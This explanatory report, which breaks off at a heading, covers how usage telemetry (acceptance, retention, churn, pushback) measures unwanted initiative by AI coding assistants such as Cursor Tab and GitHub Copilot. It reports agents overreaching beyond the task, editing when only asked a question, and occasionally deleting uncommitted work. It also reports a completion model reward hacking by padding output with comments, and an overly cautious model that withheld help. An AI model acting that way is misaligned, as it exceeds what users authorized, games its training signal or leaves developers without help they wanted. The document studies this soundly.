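# What usage data from deployed AI assistants shows about the cost of unwanted AI initiative

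## What counts as a failed initiative, and what a usage log records

A programmer asks an AI coding assistant to rename a variable. The assistant renames it throughout the file and also adds a helper function, a short reusable piece of code, which the programmer did not ask for. The programmer reads the function, decides against it and deletes it. The product's usage log records only that a few lines were added and then deleted half a minute later.

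These assistants now run inside the programs people use to write software. Some suggest the next few lines of code while the user types. Others, usually called agents, take a task in ordinary language, then read files, edit them and run commands until they stop and report back. Both often take *initiative*, which here means doing anything the user did not ask for, from showing a suggestion to changing extra files. A *failed initiative* is an unrequested act that the user would have preferred not to happen, even if the system did it competently. The helper function was a failed initiative, but the same code would have been a success if the programmer had been glad to have it, so the code alone cannot show whether an initiative failed.

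Companies look for that preference in *telemetry*, the records a product automatically collects of what users and software do. There is plenty of it. The code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day for its completion feature alone, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. But a telemetry entry records only an action, such as a keypress or a deletion, so the reason for the action has to come from another source.

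### Unwanted, or wanted and done badly

A programmer might delete the helper function because it was useless and they never wanted the assistant to add one, or because they wanted one but this version crashed on an empty list. The log records the same deletion in both cases.

The difference matters because an assistant that does unwanted things should do less or ask first, while one that does wanted things badly needs to do them better. A company that confuses the two may train a stronger model that writes better helper functions, even though users didn't want the functions at all. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats unwanted actions as a problem of authorization, separate from capability, because an agent can complete the stated task and still cause damage through steps that make sense for the goal but that the user never authorized.

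Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to count overreach and faulty code separately. They used a language model to extract episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something from 20,574 coding-agent sessions that developers had made public. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 10.20% involved "self-initiated overreach", meaning actions beyond the stated scope, and 17.82% involved faulty code. The true gap is probably wider, since people often fix small bugs without saying anything, and Tang and colleagues therefore expect their data to miss faulty code more often than overreach. Overreach is also hard to separate from misunderstanding. In 39.29% of the overreach episodes the agent had also misread the request, and when a request is vague, going too far and guessing wrong can be the same act.

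The second check threw out nearly half of the 29,896 episodes that the model had first extracted. One recurring error was that the model flagged behaviour as bad when the developer had shown no displeasure. Anyone who reads a transcript and decides that a change was excessive also risks recording their own taste.

Chat messages separate the failures better than deletions do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sessions from open-source developers, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and failure reports. A failure report means that the output does not work, and a rejection means that the user does not want it, even if it works. This is close to the distinction needed here but not identical, and the data are a better guide to whether users objected than to why. Under the labelling instructions, "that's wrong" counts as a rejection, though a user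 can say that about work they requested. A user who changes their mind halfway through counts as making a correction, though the agent may have done nothing wrong. The model that labelled the full dataset matched the human label on 79 of 100 test messages when it only had to detect an objection, but on 67 when it had to name the category.

### The signals, and one suggestion followed through them

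Now suppose the helper function appears as an inline completion, grey text at the cursor that the user accepts by pressing Tab. If the user keeps the code, it goes into a *commit*, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, and later into a *merge*, which adds those changes to the team's shared version. Seven signals may record what happens along the way. Each is a fraction with a time limit, and two figures with the same name can differ in numerator, denominator or time limit.

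| Signal | Numerator | Denominator | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions the user accepts | Suggestions shown | Until the suggestion disappears, usually seconds |
| Dismissal rate | Offers the user explicitly refuses, for instance by closing a notification | Offers shown | Until the offer disappears |
| Revert rate | Changes the user undoes | Changes accepted or applied | Seconds for an undo; days or weeks after a merge |
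| Survival rate | AI-written lines still present | AI-written lines at the starting point | Up to a stated point, such as ten minutes later or the commit |
| Code churn | New lines that someone changes or deletes soon afterwards | All new lines in the period | Often two weeks; definitions vary |
| Pushback rate | User messages that correct, reject or report a failure | User messages | The conversation so far |
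| Thumbs-down rate | Thumbs-down ratings | All ratings, or all responses | Whenever the user rates, usually at once |

The first harm is interruption, which happens as soon as the grey text appears. Cursor's model makes a prediction every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, and Jain gives distraction as the reason for keeping poor predictions off the screen. The log records when a prediction was displayed, but not whether it broke the user's train of thought.

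The user then reads the suggestion, which takes time whether or not they accept it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of programmers working with Copilot, found that they spent a large fraction of their time verifying suggestions. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) adds that below some probability of acceptance, showing a suggestion takes more of the programmer's time than it saves. That probability, P(accept | X, S, φ), is hard to estimate because it depends on the code around the cursor (X), the suggestion (S) and the programmer's state of mind (φ), and telemetry doesn't record φ. Telemetry can only be used to estimate P(accept | X, S), which averages over people who were concentrating and people who were about to take a break. To get information about φ, an earlier study had 21 programmers review recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing at each of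 1,096 suggestions, using a list of twelve states. This labelling is laborious, and no product does it for every user.

The log does record the keypress that accepts a suggestion. GitHub defines its completion acceptance rate as the percentage of suggestions that users accept, and its *About Copilot usage metrics* says that a high rate indicates relevant and useful suggestions. That is a reasonable first reading, but a programmer can also press Tab on a ten-line suggestion to keep only two of the lines.

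Refusals are harder to identify. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested ProAIDE, an assistant that offers code reviews through small notifications, and logged three outcomes. The user could *engage* by opening the suggestion, *dismiss* it by closing the notification, or *ignore* it by doing nothing. Other systems merge the last two. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a setup in which the software reports a refusal if the user keeps editing or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A user who is still reading a long function after ten seconds is therefore counted as having refused it. Recording dismissals separately avoids this but adds to the burden of an unwanted suggestion, because the user has to click to refuse it. One ProAIDE user complained that "dismissing the dialog is annoying".

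If the user accepts the helper function and then starts to change it, the extra work is now repair. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) describes how GitHub's software checks an accepted completion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds to see whether it is still there unmodified or "mostly unchanged". "Mostly unchanged" means that the edits come to less than 33% by Levenshtein distance, a count of single-character changes. The looser measure exists because a long completion that needs a few edits may still have helped. According to the paper, it is not clear how long one should wait before calling a completion persistent. GitHub has since reported "accepted and retained characters" alongside the acceptance rate in *The road to better completions*.

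A survival rate measured at the commit can cover a whole session, but the result depends heavily on which lines the denominator includes. Baumann and colleagues compute two versions. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and hands over a file from which the user commits 60 agent-written lines. The agent has produced 120 lines in all, so its "coding efficiency" is 60/120, or 50%. Its "code survival rate" counts only the 100 lines that stood at the end of the agent's work, so it is 60%. If the agent replaced the 20 lines because the user complained, the replacement lowers the efficiency figure but not the survival rate. A user who throws away everything the agent wrote makes no commit, so the session log never reaches the dataset and both averages leave out the worst sessions.

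The record is less complete after the commit. If a colleague rewrites the helper function the following week, that adds to churn, the measure behind the two-week figures that companies often quote. But people rewrite code for many reasons, and churn doesn't distinguish a changed requirement from a regretted suggestion. If the function is merged into the shared version and breaks something, the team may revert the merge, but other people may already have built on it, and the damage may last. Such cases seem to be rare. Tang and colleagues judged that in 90.50% of their episodes the developer lost only effort and trust, that 8.44% did easily reversible damage to the system, and that 11 episodes out of 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse, for instance by deleting work that the developer had not yet committed. These shares cover every kind of failure in the data, including overreach, and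 the model did worst at labeling severity, where it agreed with the human experts 64% of the time. Even with a wide margin for error, most of the visible harm is lost time.

Users can push back or give a thumbs-down at any point in a conversation. Thumbs-downs are harder to turn into a rate than pushback. If users rate 2 of 100 responses and one rating is negative, the thumbs-down rate is 50% of ratings or 1% of responses. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Wink*, a study of a coding agent inside Meta. They read hundreds of agent runs that engineers had marked "Dislike" to identify the kinds of failure, then used classifiers on ordinary traffic to measure how common each kind was.

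### Unrequested offers, and additions to requested work

Users don't request inline completions or pop-up offers, so a refusal is direct evidence about the initiative. It may not show much about the content, though. Developers who tried an early version of ProAIDE told its designers that they often turned down a suggestion because they were switching tasks, not because they objected to the suggestion itself. This is still a failed initiative by the definition above, since the user would rather not have had the offer just then, but the problem is the timing.

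An agent session starts from a request. When a programmer asks for a renamed variable and also gets a helper function, most of the result is work they requested, and somebody has to find the part they didn't, because no keypress separates the two. If the user deletes 10 lines out of 100, the log doesn't record whether those lines were an unrequested extra or a bad attempt at the task.

Nanda and colleagues used Meta's classifiers to look for "unrequested changes" directly, and detected them in 6.62% of roughly 43,000 sampled runs. This figure likely understates initiative, because their categories count some excessive editing as failure to follow instructions (15.95%). It also isn't comparable to the 10.20% from Tang and colleagues, which is a share of episodes where something had visibly gone wrong rather than of all runs.

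Benchmarks can draw the line more clearly because their designers set the limits of each test. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents created unrequested test and draft files in up to 10.33% of coding tasks and in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. These figures measure how often agents took initiative, but they can't show how often it failed, because no user was present to react. Some developers would be happy to have the extra tests.

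A developer who asks "Why is this slow?" wants a diagnosis, and an agent that replies by rewriting the function skips the step where the developer decides whether the fix is worth making. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) states the rule as "A critique is not a work order." Tang and colleagues found two recurring forms of overreach in real sessions, treating a question as permission to edit and stretching a narrow task into a broad one. According to the audit guidelines, the developer also ends up with changes they "may not have read", which weakens every signal in the table. An inline completion is at least shown to the user before they accept it, but a user who says nothing about an extra file may not know it exists.

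### What companies do with the signals

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product, so that it can attribute differences between the groups to the version. Nanda and colleagues tested a system that steers a straying agent back to its task this way, running it on half of the live traffic for 15 days. They found that engineers had to step in less often per session with the system than without it. Such a test shows which version produces more of a signal, but not whether the signal reflects what users want.

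A *reward signal* is a number used in training to make a model's behaviour more or less likely. Jain describes a simple form in which the model earns a positive number for an accepted suggestion, a negative number for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. The sizes of these numbers determine how likely acceptance must be before the model should make a suggestion. When log entries are used as rewards, their faults affect what the model learns. Under the ten-second rule in RLinf's setup, for example, training would discourage suggestions that take longer than ten seconds to read, however good they are.

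## Cursor Tab: teaching a model when to suggest nothing

Cursor's completion feature, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit, either at the cursor or elsewhere in the code. A programmer who has just finished a function might write a test for it, fix a bug in another file or stop working, and sometimes the code on the screen doesn't indicate which. Jain argues that in such cases even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning couldn't predict the next edit, so it should suggest nothing. Better predictions alone therefore can't eliminate unwanted suggestions. The model also has to learn when to suggest nothing, and by September 2025 Cursor was training it to do so on users' live reactions.

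### Learning from live refusals

Cursor uses a *policy gradient* method. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the Tab model, and one of its possible actions is to show nothing. The model chooses partly at random, so in the same situation it may show a suggestion one time and nothing the next. Each action earns a reward that depends on what the user did. The formula behind each training step is:

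∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here J(θ) is the average reward of a model with internal settings θ, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes that action, and R(s, a) is the reward. The left side gives the direction in which to change the settings to raise the average reward. The right side is an average (E) over states and actions, which Cursor can estimate from its logs of what the model showed and whether the user accepted it.

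The formula holds only if the actions in that average come from the model that Cursor is about to change. Suppose yesterday's model made a suggestion after half of all closing brackets, and today's does so after a tenth. Yesterday's log then contains five times too many of these suggestions. Engineers can correct the proportions by reweighting old records, but reweighting can't show how users would have reacted to suggestions they never saw. Cursor therefore has to deploy each new version to users before the next training step.

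Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time if traffic is even. According to Jain, most other companies train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and give users a new model only every few months.

### The break-even threshold

In Jain's example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a refused one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

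0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is greater than 0.25. Below that, showing nothing gives a higher average reward. A model that maximises its average reward will behave as if it applied this 25% limit, so nobody has to program it in.

The same reasoning works for any reward b for an acceptance and any penalty c for a refusal. Showing the suggestion is worthwhile if bp − c(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > c/(b + c). Only the ratio of c to b matters, so the threshold is 25% whenever the penalty is one third of the reward, as it would also be with rewards of 3 and −1. The threshold would be 50% if the penalty equaled the reward, and 10% if it were one ninth of the reward.

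The threshold applies to each suggestion separately, so the overall acceptance rate should be higher than the threshold. If half the suggestions shown have a 30% chance of acceptance and the other half have a 60% chance, users would accept 45% overall.

The value of one third for c is an assumption that makes the example work, and nobody derived it from how much refusals harm users. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code to suggest more. Size can change the threshold a good deal. If the reward for a longer suggestion were 1.5 and the penalty for a refusal were still 0.25, the threshold would fall to 14%. But a longer suggestion may also take longer to read, which would raise c.

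In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) tried to measure c for ordinary typing. They had nine people type 42 sentences with and without suggestions, and compared how long each person took to press the same next key. A suggestion that matched what the person was typing delayed them by about 9 milliseconds, and a wrong one by about 50. When they put delays of this size into a simulation, the best threshold was zero, so the program should always show its top suggestion.

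In that simulation, each saved character was worth 521 milliseconds, a figure taken from handwriting. At an assumed typing speed of 200 milliseconds per character, a four-letter completion saves 800 milliseconds and the threshold is about 6%, which is still very low. But Chitnis and colleagues point out that users don't like constant suggestions, so a few milliseconds of delay can't be the only downside. A multi-line code suggestion also probably burdens users more than a single word does.

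Developers also differ in how many unwanted suggestions they will tolerate. Some told GitHub that Copilot's *next edit suggestions*, a feature similar to Tab, came too eagerly, while others wanted more of them. GitHub (2026) has since added an "eagerness" option that lets each user adjust the threshold, trading the frequency of suggestions against their relevance.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

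The Tab model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accept about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

The percentage drop in refusals depends on the old model's acceptance rate, but the number of refusals falls by about 21 for every 100 suggestions the old model showed, because the number of acceptances hardly changes. If users accepted 30 of those 100, they refused 70, counting ignored suggestions as refusals. In the same situations, the new model would show 79 suggestions. Users would accept 38.4% of them, which is again about 30, and refuse about 49. With a starting acceptance rate of 20%, refusals would fall from 80 to 59, and with 40%, from 60 to 39.

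Withholding suggestions could produce this result by itself only if the model withheld almost none that users wanted. It seems more likely that the suggestions also improved, since the same model writes them and decides whether to show them. But Cursor is reporting on its own product, and Jain gives no absolute rates and doesn't explain how the company compared the two models. If the figures come from different weeks instead of a random split of users, a change in who was using Cursor, or what they used it for, could explain part of the difference.

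For comparison, GitHub ran A/B tests on three releases of its next-edit model in 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported changes, the final one using an assumed acceptance rate of 30% before each release.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions | Refusals per 100 suggestions formerly shown (70 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% | 49 |
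| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% | 79 |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% | 51 |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% | 47 |

The May and November releases had results similar to Cursor's, but GitHub had another AI model grade the suggestions instead of using live acceptances as rewards. GitHub also added training examples in which the right response was to make no edit. An earlier version, trained on finished code changes, was too cautious and often did nothing. So live training isn't the only way to get fewer suggestions without losing many acceptances. Microsoft's *VS Code Blog* (2026) announced in September that Copilot had since moved to a single model for completions and next edits.

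The April release shows that the acceptance rate can rise while the burden on users grows. Users accepted a larger share of its suggestions and hid a smaller share, but the model showed 17.9% more suggestions, and under the 30% assumption refusals rose from 70 to 79. GitHub made the May release suggest less often because developers had complained of too many suggestions.

### Filters that predict a refusal

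Copilot once had a separate filter to decide when to suggest nothing. *copilot internals*, Thakkar's account of taking apart the Copilot extension in 2022, describes a small statistical model that scored each situation before the extension requested a suggestion. The model used 11 features, including the programming language, the user's response to the previous suggestion and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15%, the extension made no request.

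The filter's weights make sense. An opening parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of 0.932 and a closing one −0.999, presumably because code after a closing parenthesis is more likely to be complete already. The filter was a logistic regression, in which weights add up on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between the two weights multiplies the odds by nearly seven, all else equal. The panel where users explicitly asked for suggestions apparently had no such filter.

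Cursor's team guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the 15% cut-off implies that a refused suggestion does a little over a sixth as much harm as an accepted one does good (0.15/0.85), about half the ratio in Jain's example.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, tested a filter that uses behaviour such as typing speed, pauses and undo commands, but not the code itself, to predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion. It blocks a request unless its score exceeds 0.1. They built the filter into an editor plugin that nine developers at their research centre used regularly. Before the filter was added, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions (18.4%). Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining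 1,422 (34.2%).

The filter can't explain all of this rise. It only removes suggestions, so it can't by itself increase acceptances per request, yet these rose from 18.4 to 22.2 per 100. If the filter had blocked only suggestions that developers would have refused, they would have accepted about 403 of the 1,422 at the old rate, or 28.4%. Something else must have caused the other six percentage points.

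Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods without random assignment, and they acknowledge that experience, the type of task or familiarity with the plugin may have affected the result. Fewer interruptions may also have made developers more willing to read the remaining suggestions. That would be a real benefit of the filter, but this study design can't separate it from the effect of practice.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had far more data in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, with 66,239 logged suggestions from 113 developers at a large technology company. They trained a small neural network on the first 80% of the records and tested it on the rest, where it predicted 97.3% of the outcomes correctly. But their results imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the test suggestions, so a program that always predicted a refusal would have been right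 about 90% of the time.

The network was still much better than a program that always predicts refusal at keeping the suggestions developers accepted. Used as a filter, that program would have hidden every suggestion, while the network would have hidden 98.5% of those developers refused and 13.6% of those they accepted. But Jiang and colleagues tested the network only on past records, so nobody has worked with an editor that used it.

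Much of its accuracy also came from the editor's version number. The company confirmed that newer editor versions tended to go with newer versions of the AI model, and developers accepted fewer suggestions in the newer ones. A filter that relies on this would show fewer suggestions to everyone who had upgraded, whether or not a particular programmer wanted help. The company might do better to find out what was wrong with the newer model.

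### The suggestions nobody saw

A product's log can record that a user rejected a suggestion, but not that a user would have wanted one the product withheld. The reward in Jain's example doesn't capture this either, because showing nothing earns zero whether the user would have accepted the suggestion or rejected it.

When the model shows nothing, it can learn what it is missing only from times when it made a suggestion in a similar situation. Policy gradient training produces some of these because the model acts partly at random. But if the chance of a suggestion in some situation falls close to zero, the model will very rarely make one there, and it may keep showing nothing even after it has become good enough to help.

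Filters that use a person's acceptance history can get stuck in a similar way. Al Awad and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both found this history to be one of the strongest predictors. A programmer who refuses many suggestions during a difficult week may see few the next week, and so have little chance to improve that history.

Logs from before a filter was in use help somewhat. Al Awad and colleagues tested their filter on 464 suggestions logged when the plugin showed everything, and it blocked only 3.5% of the ones developers had accepted. But that percentage is based on just 85 accepted suggestions, of which the filter blocked about three. No such figure exists for the 768 requests the filter blocked after its release, because the language model never wrote those suggestions. The company in Jiang and colleagues' study was already using another filter when it collected its logs, so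 they probably leave out some suggestions too.

An A/B test can reveal a drop in the total number of accepted suggestions. The 4.5% drop after GitHub's November release may mean that the new model withheld some suggestions that users would have accepted. But you can't tell from the total which suggestions those were, and better suggestions elsewhere can hide the loss.

A more direct method is to show users a small random sample of the suggestions the product would otherwise withhold. Suppose a model withholds 10,000 suggestions and the company displays a random 100 of them anyway. If users accept 12, the best estimate is a 12% acceptance rate for all 10,000, plus or minus about six percentage points. Under a 25% threshold, withholding them was right on average. If users accept 40, the model is withholding too much. The company would also need to check different situations separately, since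 an average of 12% could include a group of suggestions that users would accept half the time.

In the first case, collecting the sample means showing users 88 suggestions they don't want. For a product as large as Cursor, the burden on each user could be tiny, since sampling one request in 100,000 would still give 4,000 a day. The method also requires the model to write a suggestion when it would normally have produced none. Chitnis and colleagues did something similar in a simulation, where the program that generated their training records took a random action 5% of the time, but this interrupted no real users. Neither Jain nor GitHub reports a random-display test on real users.

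Users can also report missing suggestions. Microsoft's *NES Expected Edit Capture Feature* lets them record the edit they expected when Copilot's suggestion was wrong or failed to appear. These recordings show what a good suggestion would have contained, which random display can't do if the model's own attempt is poor. But the users who turn on the setting and make a recording are unlikely to be typical, so their reports can't show how often Copilot withholds something useful. Random display could give that rate, but only in terms of acceptances, so it would count code as a success even if the user deleted it a minute after accepting it.

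## GitHub Copilot: what accepting or refusing a suggestion means

GitHub originally tuned Copilot's completions to maximize acceptance rate, and it had some evidence for that choice. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub compared users' logs with their survey answers and found that acceptance rate explained users' sense of productivity better than measures of whether the code persisted. But people can feel productive while accepting code they soon delete.

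By October 2025 GitHub had changed its approach. It said that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, which developers had told the company weren't what they needed. A model can raise its acceptance rate by offering only what is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket, which hardly anyone refuses but which saves only one keypress.

### Counting the characters that stay

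GitHub kept acceptance rate as one of its targets and added *accepted and retained characters*, the number of suggested characters that users accept and leave in place. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to the source code of the editor VS Code, shows one way to count them. The editor marks the characters that a suggestion inserted and follows them through every later edit. After a set time, it counts the marked characters that remain unchanged. If a user accepts 100 characters and deletes a 20-character comment, the count is 80. If the user undoes the whole suggestion, it is zero. The method can miss code that the user kept. For example, if the user cuts an accepted function and pastes it elsewhere in the file, the editor treats the pasted text as the user's own.

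GitHub reported that its new completion models raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The blog index Plushcap (2025) dates the announcement to 24 October 2025. GitHub runs A/B tests of new models on users and says it releases a model only when the improvements are statistically significant, but it doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the starting values.

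If both figures are relative changes and the new models showed as many suggestions as the old ones, the retained text per accepted suggestion rose by only about 7% (1.20/1.12). Most of the gain would then have come from users accepting more often. Shorter delays, rather than better code, may explain some of that increase, because the new models responded with 35% less delay and a faster suggestion is more likely to appear before the user has typed the line.

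The two measures can also rank models differently. Suppose two models each show 100 suggestions in the same situations. Model A finishes a word or two, and Model B writes a full line or more.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each suggestion | 10 characters | 60 characters |
| Suggestions accepted, out of 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Characters accepted | 400 | 1,500 |
| Share of accepted characters retained | 90% | 60% |
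| Accepted and retained characters | 360 | 900 |
| Characters shown but not retained | 640 | 5,100 |

Model A has a higher acceptance rate, 40% to 25%, while Model B leaves two and a half times as much text in the file. Neither measure is enough to tell which model is better for users, because neither subtracts anything for the text in the last row. Model B saves more typing, but its users also have to deal with 75 long suggestions they don't want and delete 600 characters they had accepted.

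Rewarding length also causes problems. During training, an early version of GitHub's model learned to write longer completions padded with comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. GitHub calls this *reward hacking*, meaning that the model scored well without doing what its designers wanted, and responded by penalising unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't say which reward caused the padding, but a reward based on retained characters would have the same weakness, because a harmless comment raises the score whenever the user doesn't bother to delete it.

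### Accepting first and checking later

A user who accepts a suggestion in full may not have decided whether they want it. The 21 programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* often pressed Tab before properly checking the code. Some wanted to see it in the editor's usual colours instead of grey. Others were getting a longer piece of code one line at a time and couldn't judge the first line until they had seen the rest. In that case, the log records several acceptances before the programmer has decided whether to keep any of the code.

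The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without a full check, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. They accepted the unchecked suggestions after an average of 3.25 seconds, but this leaves out the checking they did afterwards, which brought the average to 15.21 seconds. The study concluded that accepting suggestions before checking them inflates acceptance rates, and recommended counting the accepted suggestions that survive for a period such as ten minutes. It used the August 2022 version of Copilot and recorded only 61 cases of postponed checking, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But one reason for postponing, that grey text is harder to read, applies to any editor that shows suggestions in grey.

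An undo is therefore ambiguous too. Suppose the programmer who was offered an unwanted helper function presses Tab to see it better, then undoes it. The log contains an acceptance, although the programmer never agreed to keep anything. Counting the characters retained after the undo would correct this to zero, but it wouldn't show whether the function was unwanted or just broken.

### The Clover study

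In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded what students did immediately after pressing Tab. They built a completion tool called Clover, which suggests one line at a time, and gave it to students in a second programming course at Temple University. The analysis covers 55 students, who had an hour to work on one exercise.

On average, a student pressed Tab to insert about 35 suggestions, then left 17.1 unchanged, edited 17.7 at once and deleted 0.6 at once. They also typed out 1.3 suggestions by hand and ignored 36.3. Hutchison and colleagues count a suggestion as accepted only if the student left it unmodified or typed it out, which gives about 25% of the suggestions shown. A product that logs every press of Tab as an acceptance would report about 48% for the same students. Some students pressed Tab far more than others.

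The researchers had Clover occasionally show a line that was wrong for the task, to test whether students were reading what they accepted. A student who needed `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might see `count--`, which subtracts one. Students who accepted such a line failed an *attention check*. The researchers didn't warn them about these lines.

Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab, without immediately editing them, failed many more of the checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. So a high acceptance rate can be a sign that a user isn't reading carefully, which is nearly the opposite of the usual interpretation.

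But part of this correlation is built into the measure. The wrong lines were among the suggestions shown, so a student who accepts everything fails every check. A student who accepts 80% of ordinary lines and 40% of wrong ones would fail twice as many checks as a student who accepts 20% of each, even though only the first is telling good lines from bad ones. The published correlation is therefore good evidence that frequent accepters let more wrong lines through, but weaker evidence that they are worse at recognising them.

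Failing the checks was also only weakly correlated (−0.17) with the number of tests a student's finished program passed. Some students may have been checking later, like the programmers in *Reading Between the Lines*. Students who acted on suggestions quickly tended to run their code more often, which can expose a wrong line. Clover didn't follow accepted lines beyond the first edit, so students may have removed or corrected some of the wrong ones a few minutes later. The participants were also beginners working on a single exercise for course credit, and experienced programmers may behave differently.

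### Refusing the code but wanting the help

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Copilot's log recorded a refusal when the user pressed Escape or typed something that differed from the suggestion. One programmer wrote a comment to get Copilot to supply code that would find the position of the largest value in a table. Copilot suggested code that found the value instead, so the programmer refused it, reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion. The log contains a refusal, but the programmer wanted a suggestion and would have been worse off if Copilot had suggested nothing.

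The programmers often wrote comments or code meant to prompt Copilot. While writing these prompts, they accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions that appeared, yet 81.3% of their 59 attempts to get code this way ended with an accepted suggestion. They probably refused many suggestions because Copilot interrupted with its own wording before they had finished the prompt. They didn't want a suggestion at that moment, but they were about to. If GitHub treated all of these refusals as a reason to suggest less, it could take away the help along with the interruptions.

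Someone typing quickly can also refuse a suggestion before reading it. Visual Studio, another Microsoft editor, requests a completion at every keystroke by default. Microsoft (2025) reported that users found completions sometimes appeared too quickly and interfered with their typing, and that August it added an option to hold them back while the user types.

Some suggestions that appear to be refused are actually used. In the Clover study, 34 of the 55 students typed out at least one suggestion character by character, which a count of Tab presses would miss.

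Deliberately hiding a suggestion is better evidence that it bothered the user, and GitHub tracks this separately for next edit suggestions. The April 2025 release probably drew more refusals because it showed 17.9% more suggestions, but its hide rate fell by 17.5%. If the hide rate is a share of suggestions shown, the total number of hidden suggestions fell by about 3% (1.179 × 0.825 = 0.97). Users may have been able to pass over most of the extra suggestions easily. Those suggestions still took up screen space and perhaps some attention, but the rise in refusals overstates how much users objected.

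### Why developers turn down AI code reviews

Developers can dismiss an inline suggestion without explaining why, but in code review they sometimes write down their reasons. Before a team merges a set of changes, a reviewer reads them and leaves comments, some of which contain replacement code that the developer can apply directly. AI agents now write many such comments. A team chooses to switch the agent on, but the developer usually hasn't asked for any particular suggestion.

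Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers, or about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from humans. But they also received about 73,400 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt, compared with 11,200 from humans.

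The gap remains when suggestions of the same type are compared. Developers adopted 16.8% of AI agents' suggestions for improving code and 59.2% of humans', and for suggestions about defects the figures were 16.7% and 53.7%. But the comparison may make human reviewers look better than they are. A colleague can often block a merge until the developer makes a change, and ignoring a colleague is rude, while ignoring a bot usually has no consequences. Developers may therefore have adopted some human suggestions they didn't want.

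A suggestion counts as adopted only if a later commit changed the same line, the new line was more similar to the suggested code than to the original, and the change survived until the merge. If the team abandoned the whole set of changes, a suggestion that the developer had gladly applied counts as unadopted.

To find out why developers didn't adopt AI suggestions, Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 cases in which someone had replied. A language model proposed a reason for each case, and a researcher reviewed it. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of those reasons in terms of failed initiative.

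| Reason | Share of 383 | Was the suggestion unwanted? |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% | Unclear, since the underlying problem may have been real |
| The developer made a different fix | 24.0% | No, the developer wanted the problem solved |
| It was unnecessary or already handled | 16.4% | Yes |
| The developer said it was fixed, but no matching commit exists | 11.2% | Probably not |
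| The developer preferred another implementation or style | 10.2% | Partly, since the developer may have shared the concern |
| The developer left it for later | about 8.5% (the remainder) | No, but it came too early |
| The reply was unclear | 1.0% | Unknown |

Only the "unnecessary or already handled" group, about 63 suggestions (16.4%), was clearly unwanted. Adding every case in which the developer preferred another approach raises the unwanted share to 26.6%. Adding every incorrect suggestion as well raises it to 55.3%, which is surely too high. An agent that finds a real bug but proposes a broken fix has a capability problem, and the developer might still be glad that it pointed out the bug. In about 44% of cases, the developer solved the problem another way, claimed to have solved it or planned to solve it later. The acceptance log would record all of these as failures, even though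 the comment may have brought the problem to the developer's attention.

These shares don't represent all 73,400 unadopted suggestions, because the sample includes only suggestions that got a reply, and between 85% and 87% of the reviews that AI agents started ended without one. Developers who plan to fix something later have a reason to say so, but those who find a comment pointless can ignore it, so the share of unwanted suggestions is probably higher overall than in the sample. A project could estimate it by asking developers about a random selection of the comments they ignored, though each question would interrupt them again.

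## ProAIDE: the same assistant offering help at three different moments

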